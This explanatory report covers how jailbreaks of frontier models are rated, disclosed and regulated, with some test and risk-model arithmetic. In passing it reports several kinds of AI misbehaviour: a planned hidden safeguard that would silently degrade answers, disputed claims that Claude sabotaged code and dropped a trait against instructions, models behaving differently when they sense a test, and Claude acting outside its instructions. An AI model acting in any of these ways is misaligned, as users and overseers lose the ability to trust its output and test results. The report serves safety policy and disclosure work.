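The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends the levels to be roughly exponential, each several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores suits such a scale because it works like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying numbers. If a jailbreak became three times as useful to an attacker and three times as easy to use, it would be nine times as serious, and each change would add the same amount to the total score.

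If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This is sensible in principle, since a jailbreak does no extra harm if it only provides what everyone already has.

An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, that the provider can't repair the weakness quickly, or that the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another known one. Almost any jailbreak of an open-weight model would qualify for a higher level for the second reason, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

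#### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a vast number of Java applications use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines that someone had jailbroken an AI model and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because only the attacker would have known about this way into a great many systems.

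If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, and the calculated level might be lower than the danger warranted. The assessor could then use discretion to raise it, since one of Anthropic's examples for using that discretion is a critical, hard-to-discover flaw in widely deployed software.

Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell again. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the level changed because other tools can now find the flaw.

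Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Unlike a CJS rating, Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10 long after scanners could detect the flaw, because CVSS rates the damage a flaw could do to a system that still has it. CJS rates how much a jailbreak helped someone find the flaw. But someone who sees "CJS-0" beside the name Log4Shell could easily conclude that the flaw no longer matters and leave a vulnerable server unrepaired.

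#### Scoring the Amazon report

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score at or near 0 for capability gain, because eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration and at least three could find the vulnerabilities. That would rate the technique CJS-0, or a very low level at most.

An official who thought the technique might also unlock Fable 5's strongest abilities would score its gain much higher and go on to score the other axes. The technique revealed several vulnerabilities, so it would probably score above 0 for breadth. Discoverability is harder to score. Amazon's researchers reported the technique within about two days of Fable 5's release, which suggests that finding it didn't take months (although Amazon, as a partner and host, may have had the model earlier). But Amazon kept the technique confidential, and under the draft that alone can reduce the discoverability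 score to 0.

That rule seems too generous. A promise of secrecy from Amazon doesn't stop others from finding the same technique, and a technique that took one team two days to find may take another team three. If officials were right about the China-linked group, it already had the method while the first known finder was still keeping it secret. An assessor could instead score how hard the technique is to find independently, and record separately whether it has leaked.

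The scale might have shown both sides that they disagreed mostly about capability gain, which a test on harder flaws could have addressed quickly. But the scale would not have settled whether the Commerce Department should act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for scoring jailbreaks from two decades of experience with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. CVSS scores a flaw's severity, but security teams also needed EPSS to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw and SSVC to help decide what to do about it.

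Anthropic has begun to link severity levels to responses, but only for the most severe jailbreaks. It promises to start putting preliminary protections in place for these as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect against power grids or banks. The Amazon report was far less severe than that, and the draft has no agreed rule for the cases in between, where a government might want a model withdrawn and its developer might want two weeks to train a classifier.

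Other companies also have an interest in such a rule. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first offered it to a small group of vetted partners, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, whose four factors closely resemble Anthropic's. They are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Kumari, *Explained*). An assessor rates each from 0 to 3, considering both how severe a jailbreak's effects would be and how likely they are (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, invited comments until December 21 and planned to test the framework on different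 jailbreaks.

| | Anthropic's CJS scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Early draft, July 2026 | Version 1.0, November 2026, open for comment |
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain; breadth | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How easily an attacker could use it | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| How the factors combine | The assessor adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4 | Four ratings from 0 to 3, within limits that capability gain sets |
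| Role of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the assessment at CJS-0 | Both a floor and a ceiling for the result |
| Field | Cyber | Cyber |

The main difference is how much the other factors can make up for a small capability gain. Two invented jailbreaks of Tern, the imaginary coding assistant, illustrate this, with every factor rated from 0 to 3. The first gives attackers slightly better help than a free tool, but it works on everything, takes one prompt, and is widely available online. The second lets an ordinary programmer attack like an expert, but it works for only one type of target, takes weeks of work, and is known to almost nobody.

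| | Gain | Breadth | Ease of use | Ease of discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, slight help | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Obscure, expert-level help | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Adding the scores ranks the well-known jailbreak far above the obscure one, even though the well-known one barely helps anyone. Anthropic's draft adds its scores, so it could produce this kind of ranking. An assessor could raise the obscure jailbreak's level but couldn't lower the well-known one's, and Tern's developer might spend its first week on the less dangerous problem. Under the Forum's approach, the well-known jailbreak's small gain would limit how high it could be rated, and the obscure one's large gain would keep its rating from falling too low.

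The drawback of a ceiling is that an assessor could underrate a jailbreak that helps many users slightly, because the ceiling depends on the help given to one attacker. If such a jailbreak reached a million users, the total harm might exceed that of a powerful technique known to three people. Neither scale can settle by arithmetic whether small improvements for many attackers matter as much as a large improvement for a few.

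The Forum's second factor, scope, may also overlap with its first, gain. In Kumari's account, scope covers how broad "or powerful" the unlocked capability is, while Anthropic's breadth counts only how many tasks and targets a technique works on. If one assessor counts power under both gain and scope, and another counts it only under gain, the first will count the same quality twice and the two will rate the same evidence differently.

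Kumari also reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak that gets a paragraph of text from a chatbot might let an attacker take customer records if it's used on an AI agent connected to a company's databases. None of the four factors directly measures what the model is connected to, so a customer that gives an agent wide access shouldn't assume that a low rating applies to its own system.

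### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure capability gain against what is available at the time, and the case for doing so is strong. Fable 5's classifiers hinder programmers and defenders, and it would be wasteful to treat a bypass as an emergency when it gives only what a free model offers. A fixed baseline would also force providers to keep rating old techniques as critical long after every scanner could perform them.

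But a moving baseline lets the provider with the weakest safeguards set the standard for the rest. If one company's model will find a certain kind of flaw for anyone, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do the same scores 0, and Anthropic has less reason to fix it. If Anthropic doesn't fix it, other companies can cite Fable 5 when somebody reports the same problem in their models. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave help with finding such flaws available everywhere.

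Assessors should therefore state what their baseline includes. It should include widely available open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. A rival's hosted model is weaker grounds for a baseline, because its provider could fix the filters and lower the baseline again. In the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7's success is therefore better evidence of a small gain than GPT-5.5's, provided attackers can download Kimi's weights. Techzine describes Kimi as open source, which suggests they can.

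The assessor also has to compare reliability. Suppose one in 50 of a weaker model's reports describes a real flaw, compared with four in five for a jailbroken Fable 5, and an expert needs an hour to check each report. An attacker would spend an average of 50 hours to find a real flaw with the weaker model and 75 minutes with Fable 5. Although both models can find the flaw, the jailbreak would save more than a week's work. Anthropic's draft lowers a jailbreak's score when its output is unreliable, and a fair comparison has to apply the same discount to the tools in the baseline.

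Finally, a score applies only to a particular model at a particular date. A technique that scored CJS-0 on Fable 5 in June, because it revealed only easy flaws, might reveal hard ones on a stronger successor. The developer would need to rescore it for each new model and whenever better public tools reduce the gain it offers. Old scores listed without their dates, models and baselines would soon become misleading.

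### Developers grading their own jailbreaks

Techzine objects that Anthropic is trying to set rules for the whole industry. Anthropic did invite comment from academia, civil society and government, and an industry body now backs the Forum's framework. But the Forum's members build the models that the framework will be used to assess, and a developer that has just launched a model has an obvious reason to call a jailbreak minor even when it is serious.

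Assessors may only raise a CJS level, so a company embarrassed by the result can't lower it after scoring. But the company can still choose low scores to begin with. Capability gain is the easiest score to get wrong, because it depends on which rival models the company tests, with what prompts and how many times. A capability gain score of 0 ends the assessment before anyone considers the other axes.

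Governments and rivals also have biases. An official who would be blamed for an attack may overrate a jailbreak, and a competitor may welcome seeing one taken seriously. Amazon's interests were especially mixed, because it sold Fable 5 to its cloud customers and also helped draft the scale.

A second assessor, with access to the technique and to the model with and without its safeguards, could score each case before seeing the developer's scores. Suppose the developer gives a jailbreak 0 for capability gain and the second assessor gives it 3. Publishing both scores and the models each party used as a baseline would reveal a disagreement that a single "low" rating would hide, without helping anyone reproduce the technique. In the Fable 5 case, readers have Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, a government order that gave no technical reasons, and a statement in which Amazon declined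 to discuss the matter.

### Why the scales stop at cyber

Fable 5's classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, but neither scale has a level for a jailbreak that gets the model to help with dangerous biology. Anthropic and the Forum could reuse the four factors for such a jailbreak fairly easily, but scoring them would be difficult.

In cybersecurity, a tester can measure capability gain by running the same task with other models and checking in an isolated system whether the exploit works. Nobody can safely test a pathogen recipe this way. Assessors would have to rely on expert opinion and experiments with harmless substitutes, so two honest teams could easily rate the same bypass a level or more apart.

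After a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's owner can also fix it, and the information gradually loses its value, as it did with Log4Shell, but a description of how to make a toxin stays useful to an attacker for as long as the ingredients are available. Even so, the description becomes part of the baseline once it is public, and a later jailbreak that reveals it again would score 0 for capability gain. That score might be a fair measure of the later jailbreak, but it would be a poor reason for a provider to stop blocking the request, because an attacker who hasn't found the public source may still get the answer from the model.

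## What providers publish and how outsiders report flaws

Most customers never test a safeguard themselves and rely on what the developer publishes, mainly in the system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. People outside the company also find flaws, and they need a way to tell the developer, and eventually the public, without helping attackers.

### What the cards tell a reader

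To use a test result, a reader has to know which configuration the developer tested, which products the result covers and what went wrong. The table compares what the three companies have published on these points for four recent models.

| Model | Configuration tested | Products or hosts | Failures and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Separates the two forms; ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1 | Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted users; cloud rules are on separate support pages | Fable's classifiers still block some harmless requests |
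| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | Tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production | Agent tests covered Claude Code and computer use | Lowest refusal rate for malicious agent requests among the models tested |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Gives separate results for standard and trusted access | Names the products that one monitor covers, and an API that it doesn't | Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests |
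| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | Sorts its assessment by field of risk | Google Cloud describes abuse monitoring on separate pages | Google calls its approach to models that act against their developers' intentions exploratory |

The Opus 5.5 result suggests that the product relies more heavily on its production safeguards than its predecessors did. Customers can't conclude from it that the finished product is easier to misuse, because those safeguards may catch what the model accepts.

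Anthropic says in both of its September cards that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of the severity scale Anthropic drafted in July, there could still be jailbreaks at the next level down, "high". Readers would learn more if Anthropic stated the highest severity it had found.

A system card describes a model at release, so readers have to look elsewhere for later changes. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A classifier can change several times between these publications. Anthropic announced the August revision of Fable 5's biology classifier in a separate post.

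The next model's card can fill in some of this history. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. But Anthropic had added a classifier in July that flagged harmless requests more often, so a customer who used Fable 5 in August can't tell from this comparison how much has changed since then.

Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's July list of blocked uses for Fable 5 included searches for flaws that other models couldn't easily find. A tester who reused the July requests on Fable 5.1 would therefore mistake some intended answers for safeguard failures.

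A card can report many test results but omit the result that would cross a safety threshold. In the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing some biology work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. The omission matters because developers use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

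Anthropic disclosed a limit of its tests. Help Net Security reports that both 5.2 models commented on possibly being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, its measured refusal rate will be too high. This is a bigger problem for tests of refusal training than for tests of the filters, because a separate classifier doesn't depend in the same way on whether the model treats a prompt as a test.

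Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, so it can't tell a customer what protects the newer Gemini 4 models.

Researchers had less information two years earlier. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that most developers didn't make clear which version of a model was running or which filters were in place. Researchers therefore struggled to reproduce each other's results.

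### The answers Fable 5 would have quietly made worse

Understanding AI reports that Anthropic disclosed a hidden safeguard on page 13 of its card for Fable 5. Anthropic planned to subtly degrade the model's answers to requests that appeared to be "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. According to the card, the change "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic seemed worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

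The card came out on Tuesday, June 9, and drew immediate criticism. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics would be unable to benchmark the model properly or use it for public-interest research. On Wednesday evening, Anthropic announced that it would instead send these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

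The critics worried that the hidden safeguard would distort benchmarks. Suppose a researcher tests Fable 5 on 200 questions about training language models, and the safeguard affects 50 of the answers. If the model normally gets 80 per cent right but only 40 per cent when degraded, it will score 70 per cent. The researcher would publish that figure as a measure of the model's ability, unable to tell which 50 answers were affected. With a visible fallback, the researcher can report them separately.

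Hiding a safeguard helps defend against attackers. An attacker who sees a block can change the request and try again, while one who gets a poor answer may not realise that a filter was involved. But an honest user who doesn't know about the block can't appeal against it and has no reason to switch to another model. They may also act on the bad answer, which is worse than getting none.

Anyone could read the plan on page 13, but a customer can't tell from a general warning whether the answer on their screen is affected. The notice has to come with the answer, as it now does in Anthropic's apps when Fable 5 falls back to another model.

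The episode probably also made Anthropic's later denials harder to believe. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes claims in late November, disputed by Anthropic, that Claude was covertly sabotaging machine-learning work. One developer showed that an image model he had built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. The founder of a dating company had Neon check whether Claude had sabotaged his code, and Neon reported that it had.

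This is weak evidence of a hidden safeguard. The two image models may have differed in many ways, and the founder asked a leading question. His logs reportedly show Claude's helper agents treating skin tone as a "protected" trait and dropping it against instructions, but that could be bad judgement by the model rather than a safeguard Anthropic had installed. A user can't easily tell which explanation is right. Anthropic could make this easier by marking every answer that a safeguard has changed and letting an outside evaluator check for unmarked changes.

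### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material, including images that aren't in any database of known material. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) is a much more useful kind of disclosure, with sections on offline and online evaluation, performance across demographic groups, tests by partners and known limitations.

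An offline evaluation uses a fixed set of labelled images, and an online evaluation uses live traffic. The results can differ greatly because abusive images are much rarer in live traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 85 per cent of abusive images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If half the images in the test set are abusive, about 99 per cent of its flags will be correct. If one image in 1,000 is abusive, only about 8 per cent of the flags will be correct. A company that planned its review team around the offline figure would have far too few reviewers.

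OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with that estimate. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10 to about 19 per cent.

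The comparison can't show how many abusive images both tools miss. To find out, reviewers would have to examine a large sample of the images that neither tool flagged.

Three early partners also reported results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. Only SafetyKit's figure gives any indication of how much the classifier missed, because the other two cover only flagged material.

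The card's results differ by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore two and a half to four times as high. If the test images are representative, organisations that rely on the classifier will protect Black children less well.

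An organisation that knows this can lower its flagging threshold or send more images to human reviewers. OpenAI could have avoided criticism by publishing only an average. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism or liability is a major obstacle to this kind of openness. They argue that other companies' classifiers may well have similar gaps, but nobody can check because those companies don't publish cards.

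ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and states that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. ROOST, which makes free safety software, calls the card the first for a classifier of this kind. ROOST was also a launch partner, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works there, so the two favourable reviews aren't fully independent. The figures matter more than the praise, and OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks.

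The card covers a single classifier, but a finished product usually combines several safeguards. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, describes one check on the user's request and another on the finished picture. A reader would want the catch rate for each check and for both together. If each catches 90 per cent of harmful cases, the pair would catch 99 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 90 per cent if they missed the same cases.

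### Who should see what

If a developer publishes the model version, the hours of testing and the false positive rate, customers can judge the result and attackers learn very little. Customers can't do much with a working jailbreak, but attackers can use it immediately. It is harder to decide whether to publish details that fall between these extremes, and developers often give different readers different versions.

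In October, Anthropic reported cases in which Claude had acted outside its instructions, some of them on US government websites. It described the types of behaviour publicly but withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The incidents concerned the model's own behaviour rather than misuse, but the same approach suits the disclosure of flaws in safeguards.

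| Detail | Public summary | Evaluators and government |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and safeguards switched on | In full | In full |
| Products, hosts and account types covered | In full | In full, with proof for each host |
| Testers' hours, attempts and access | In full | In full, with records of the tests |
| False positive and miss rates | By field of risk | By filter and type of request |
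| Most serious task a tester completed | In general terms | Full record of the test |
| Classifier thresholds and training data | Withheld | For evaluators who test the filters directly |
| Working jailbreaks | Withheld | For those who need them to repair or retest |

This division is a proposal, and parts of it are debatable. An attacker could use the miss rate by field to choose which field to try first, but they would still need a method, and they could probably learn as much from a few evenings of trial and error. Publishing miss rates for each narrow type of request would be riskier because it could reveal a specific gap.

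A developer can usually describe a weakness more fully after repairing it, unless the same technique still works on older models or other companies' products. Nobody can repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so some details may never become safe to publish.

In a tiered system, the public can't check whether the summary is fair. A developer could show evaluators ten serious failures and publish a sentence about "some limitations". Evaluators who read the full version should be free to say publicly whether the summary is accurate, even if they can't give their reasons. A developer can also explain what it has removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

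### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has detailed rules on safeguard testing. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must test whether their safeguards work as intended, whether people can get around them and whether they weaken over time. The tests must use state-of-the-art attack methods.

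The results go into a report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The developer has to describe each safeguard and its limitations, and say what access and resources the evaluators had. It must also include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can't show only its best examples. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires.

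Developers normally have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They must also update it when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change, they have to finish the update before the change reaches the market. Loosening a classifier could fall under this rule, depending on how heavily those reasons relied on the stricter version.

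The public sees much less, because the Code requires developers to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries must leave out anything that would make safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commercial exception could be wide, because a company might argue that publishing a high false positive rate would help its competitors.

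California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards work. With each new frontier model, they must publicly summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must follow their published framework, but the law doesn't set a minimum test for any safeguard.

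Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models and reports of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't receive a full, unredacted report on each model, as the regulator does under the EU Code. Developers can redact what they need to from public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

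California's definition of an incident excludes many events that would change a claim about safeguards. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm generally doesn't count, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU Code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach to published frameworks, model reports and redactions, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

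### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with any concrete route for such reports. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. Gleave therefore knows the process well, but FAR.AI might gain work if the system relied more on outside testers.

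OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they don't see the criteria the company will use to grade their reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

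Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, but these agreements have no end date. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company repaired the flaw, then published. They could also warn other affected companies in the meantime.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on Tern, the invented coding assistant, and on two rival models. If the researcher reports it to Tern's developer under an NDA like these, it is unclear whether they may tell the rival models' developers. Tern's developer could fix its filters within a week while the other models stayed exposed for months. The researcher could refuse to sign the NDA, but would then have no safe way to report the jailbreak to anyone.

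Anthropic has more open rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without an NDA, and researchers can share their findings with other developers and publish them once they have agreed the timing of publication with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic opened it because the US government's suspension of Fable 5 put the company under pressure, and they want the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Those may warrant more caution, since a pathogen can't be patched like software, but that is a better reason for a longer embargo than for a permanent ban on publication.

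Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes or have no such programme. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper says that he sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but a company should answer reports of this kind.

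#### Google's reason

Google says disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to report them through the tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples.

The Amazon report on Fable 5 partly supports both sides. Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the specific technique within about three weeks, so a useful repair doesn't have to take years. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests and may not stop variations on the technique. Google is probably right that a lasting solution takes longer, but a developer can't start work on one until it knows about the weakness.

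Google's own reporting tools are also a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but get no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to describe the technique that produced it, which Google's engineers would most need to know.

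Legal risk may give companies another reason to avoid these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue the developer for negligence. Ignoring an emailed report creates less of a record than grading it and setting a date for the repair. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that it explains any particular company's silence.

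Researchers face legal risks too. Looking for harmful answers can break a provider's terms of use, and Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that companies' promises not to pursue researchers might be too weak to reassure them. Providers could also suspend researchers' accounts, and few had a good appeals process. The EU Code now tells signatories not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow responsible disclosure rules. Those rules must normally allow publication within 30 business days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It isn't clear how much this helps someone who has already signed a stricter bounty agreement.

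### A public rubric and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that each developer could make immediately. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Reporting channels would stay open all year, whereas some bounties last only a month or two and cover a single product.

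Developers would also publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks. These should be detailed enough for an expert in biology or cybersecurity to tell whether a report qualifies as severe. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

Publishing a rubric could reveal dangerous information. OpenAI keeps its biology scenarios secret because the details might help an attacker, and a rubric that listed the most valuable missing steps in making a pathogen would carry the same risk. A developer could publish the general criteria and give the worked examples only to vetted experts. Shared severity scales, such as the one Anthropic has drafted for cyber jailbreaks, could provide many of the general criteria.

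In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive the reports. It would verify the researchers' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix their models before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also pay rewards from a fund that developers pay into, and publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long each company took to fix them.

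Those statistics would fill a gap in the system cards. A developer can report in its card that testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, but customers also want to know how many such jailbreaks outsiders have found since and how long the repairs took. A company that welcomes reports will receive more of them, so a developer with 40 reported jailbreaks and a median repair time of five days may be safer than one with two reports and no repairs.

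The model for the clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988 and coordinates fixes among the affected companies. No single company controls a report or can suppress it indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step. It is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to take part.

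A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves, so the clearinghouse would need strong security and a reason to delete jailbreaks it no longer used. It would also depend on developers for money, much as some evaluators depend on them for access. Fixed contributions, agreed in advance, would make it harder for a company to punish the clearinghouse for an embarrassing grade.

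The embargo also depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw. The provider of a hosted model can update its classifiers for every user at once. If the same jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the developer can protect the next version and warn the companies that host the current one, but people who already have the weights can keep using them. The clearinghouse would then have to decide how long to keep the technique secret to give those hosts time to install a filter.

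## What counts as adequate testing

The industry has no agreed pass mark for safeguards, so customers couldn't tell whether a developer's safeguards were good enough even if it published its testers' hours, its false positive rates and the products it covered. Three proposals would help. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could estimate the harm that gets past its safeguards and compare it with a limit. GovAI recommends what every developer should report. FAR.AI describes a minimum that any leading developer should already be able to meet.

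### From testers' hours to an estimate of harm

In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, red-teaming produces a curve that relates the hours a tester spends to the number of harmful requests the tester gets the model to fulfil. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to calculate how much harm the assistant adds to what would have happened anyway.

The developer starts with a world in which it never released the assistant. Experts estimate the number of attacks that novices attempt each year (a) and the average damage from a successful one (D). They also estimate how the chance of success, p(t), rises with the time t that an attacker invests, and how many attackers are willing to invest that long, which gives a distribution f(t). The expected damage per year is:

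R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer repeats the calculation for an assistant without safeguards, using tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate how much faster an attacker would progress. It then adds the safeguards. An attacker who sends Q requests a day needs r/Q days to send r requests, and the red-teaming curve gives the extra time, E(r), that it takes to get those requests past the safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

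p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards never make an attack impossible. They slow it down, and they prevent harm because some attackers give up.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, novices make 100 attempts a year, and anyone who gets answers to a set of 60 requests has a 10 per cent chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days at two requests a day. If 40 of the 100 attackers persist that long, four succeed on average. Safeguards add 45 days, and if ten attackers persist for the full 75, one succeeds. Without any assistant, the same work takes 200 days, two attackers persist, and the expected number of successes is 0.2. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds 0.8 successes a year, and the unsafeguarded one adds 3.8.

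The weak point is the estimate of attackers' patience, which no red team can measure. If 20 attackers would persist for 75 days instead of ten, the safeguarded assistant adds 1.8 successes a year, more than twice as many, with the same test results. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but a capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

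#### The threshold and the one-month rule

The developer sets a threshold by putting numbers on the risk levels in its safety policy, and doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds it. Red-teaming continues after release. If the forecast shows the risk rising above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that removes all the protection at once. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to carry out an attack, so a developer that responded within a month would have had two months to spare. A one-month response would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number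 of attempts, which seems optimistic if it is widely reported.

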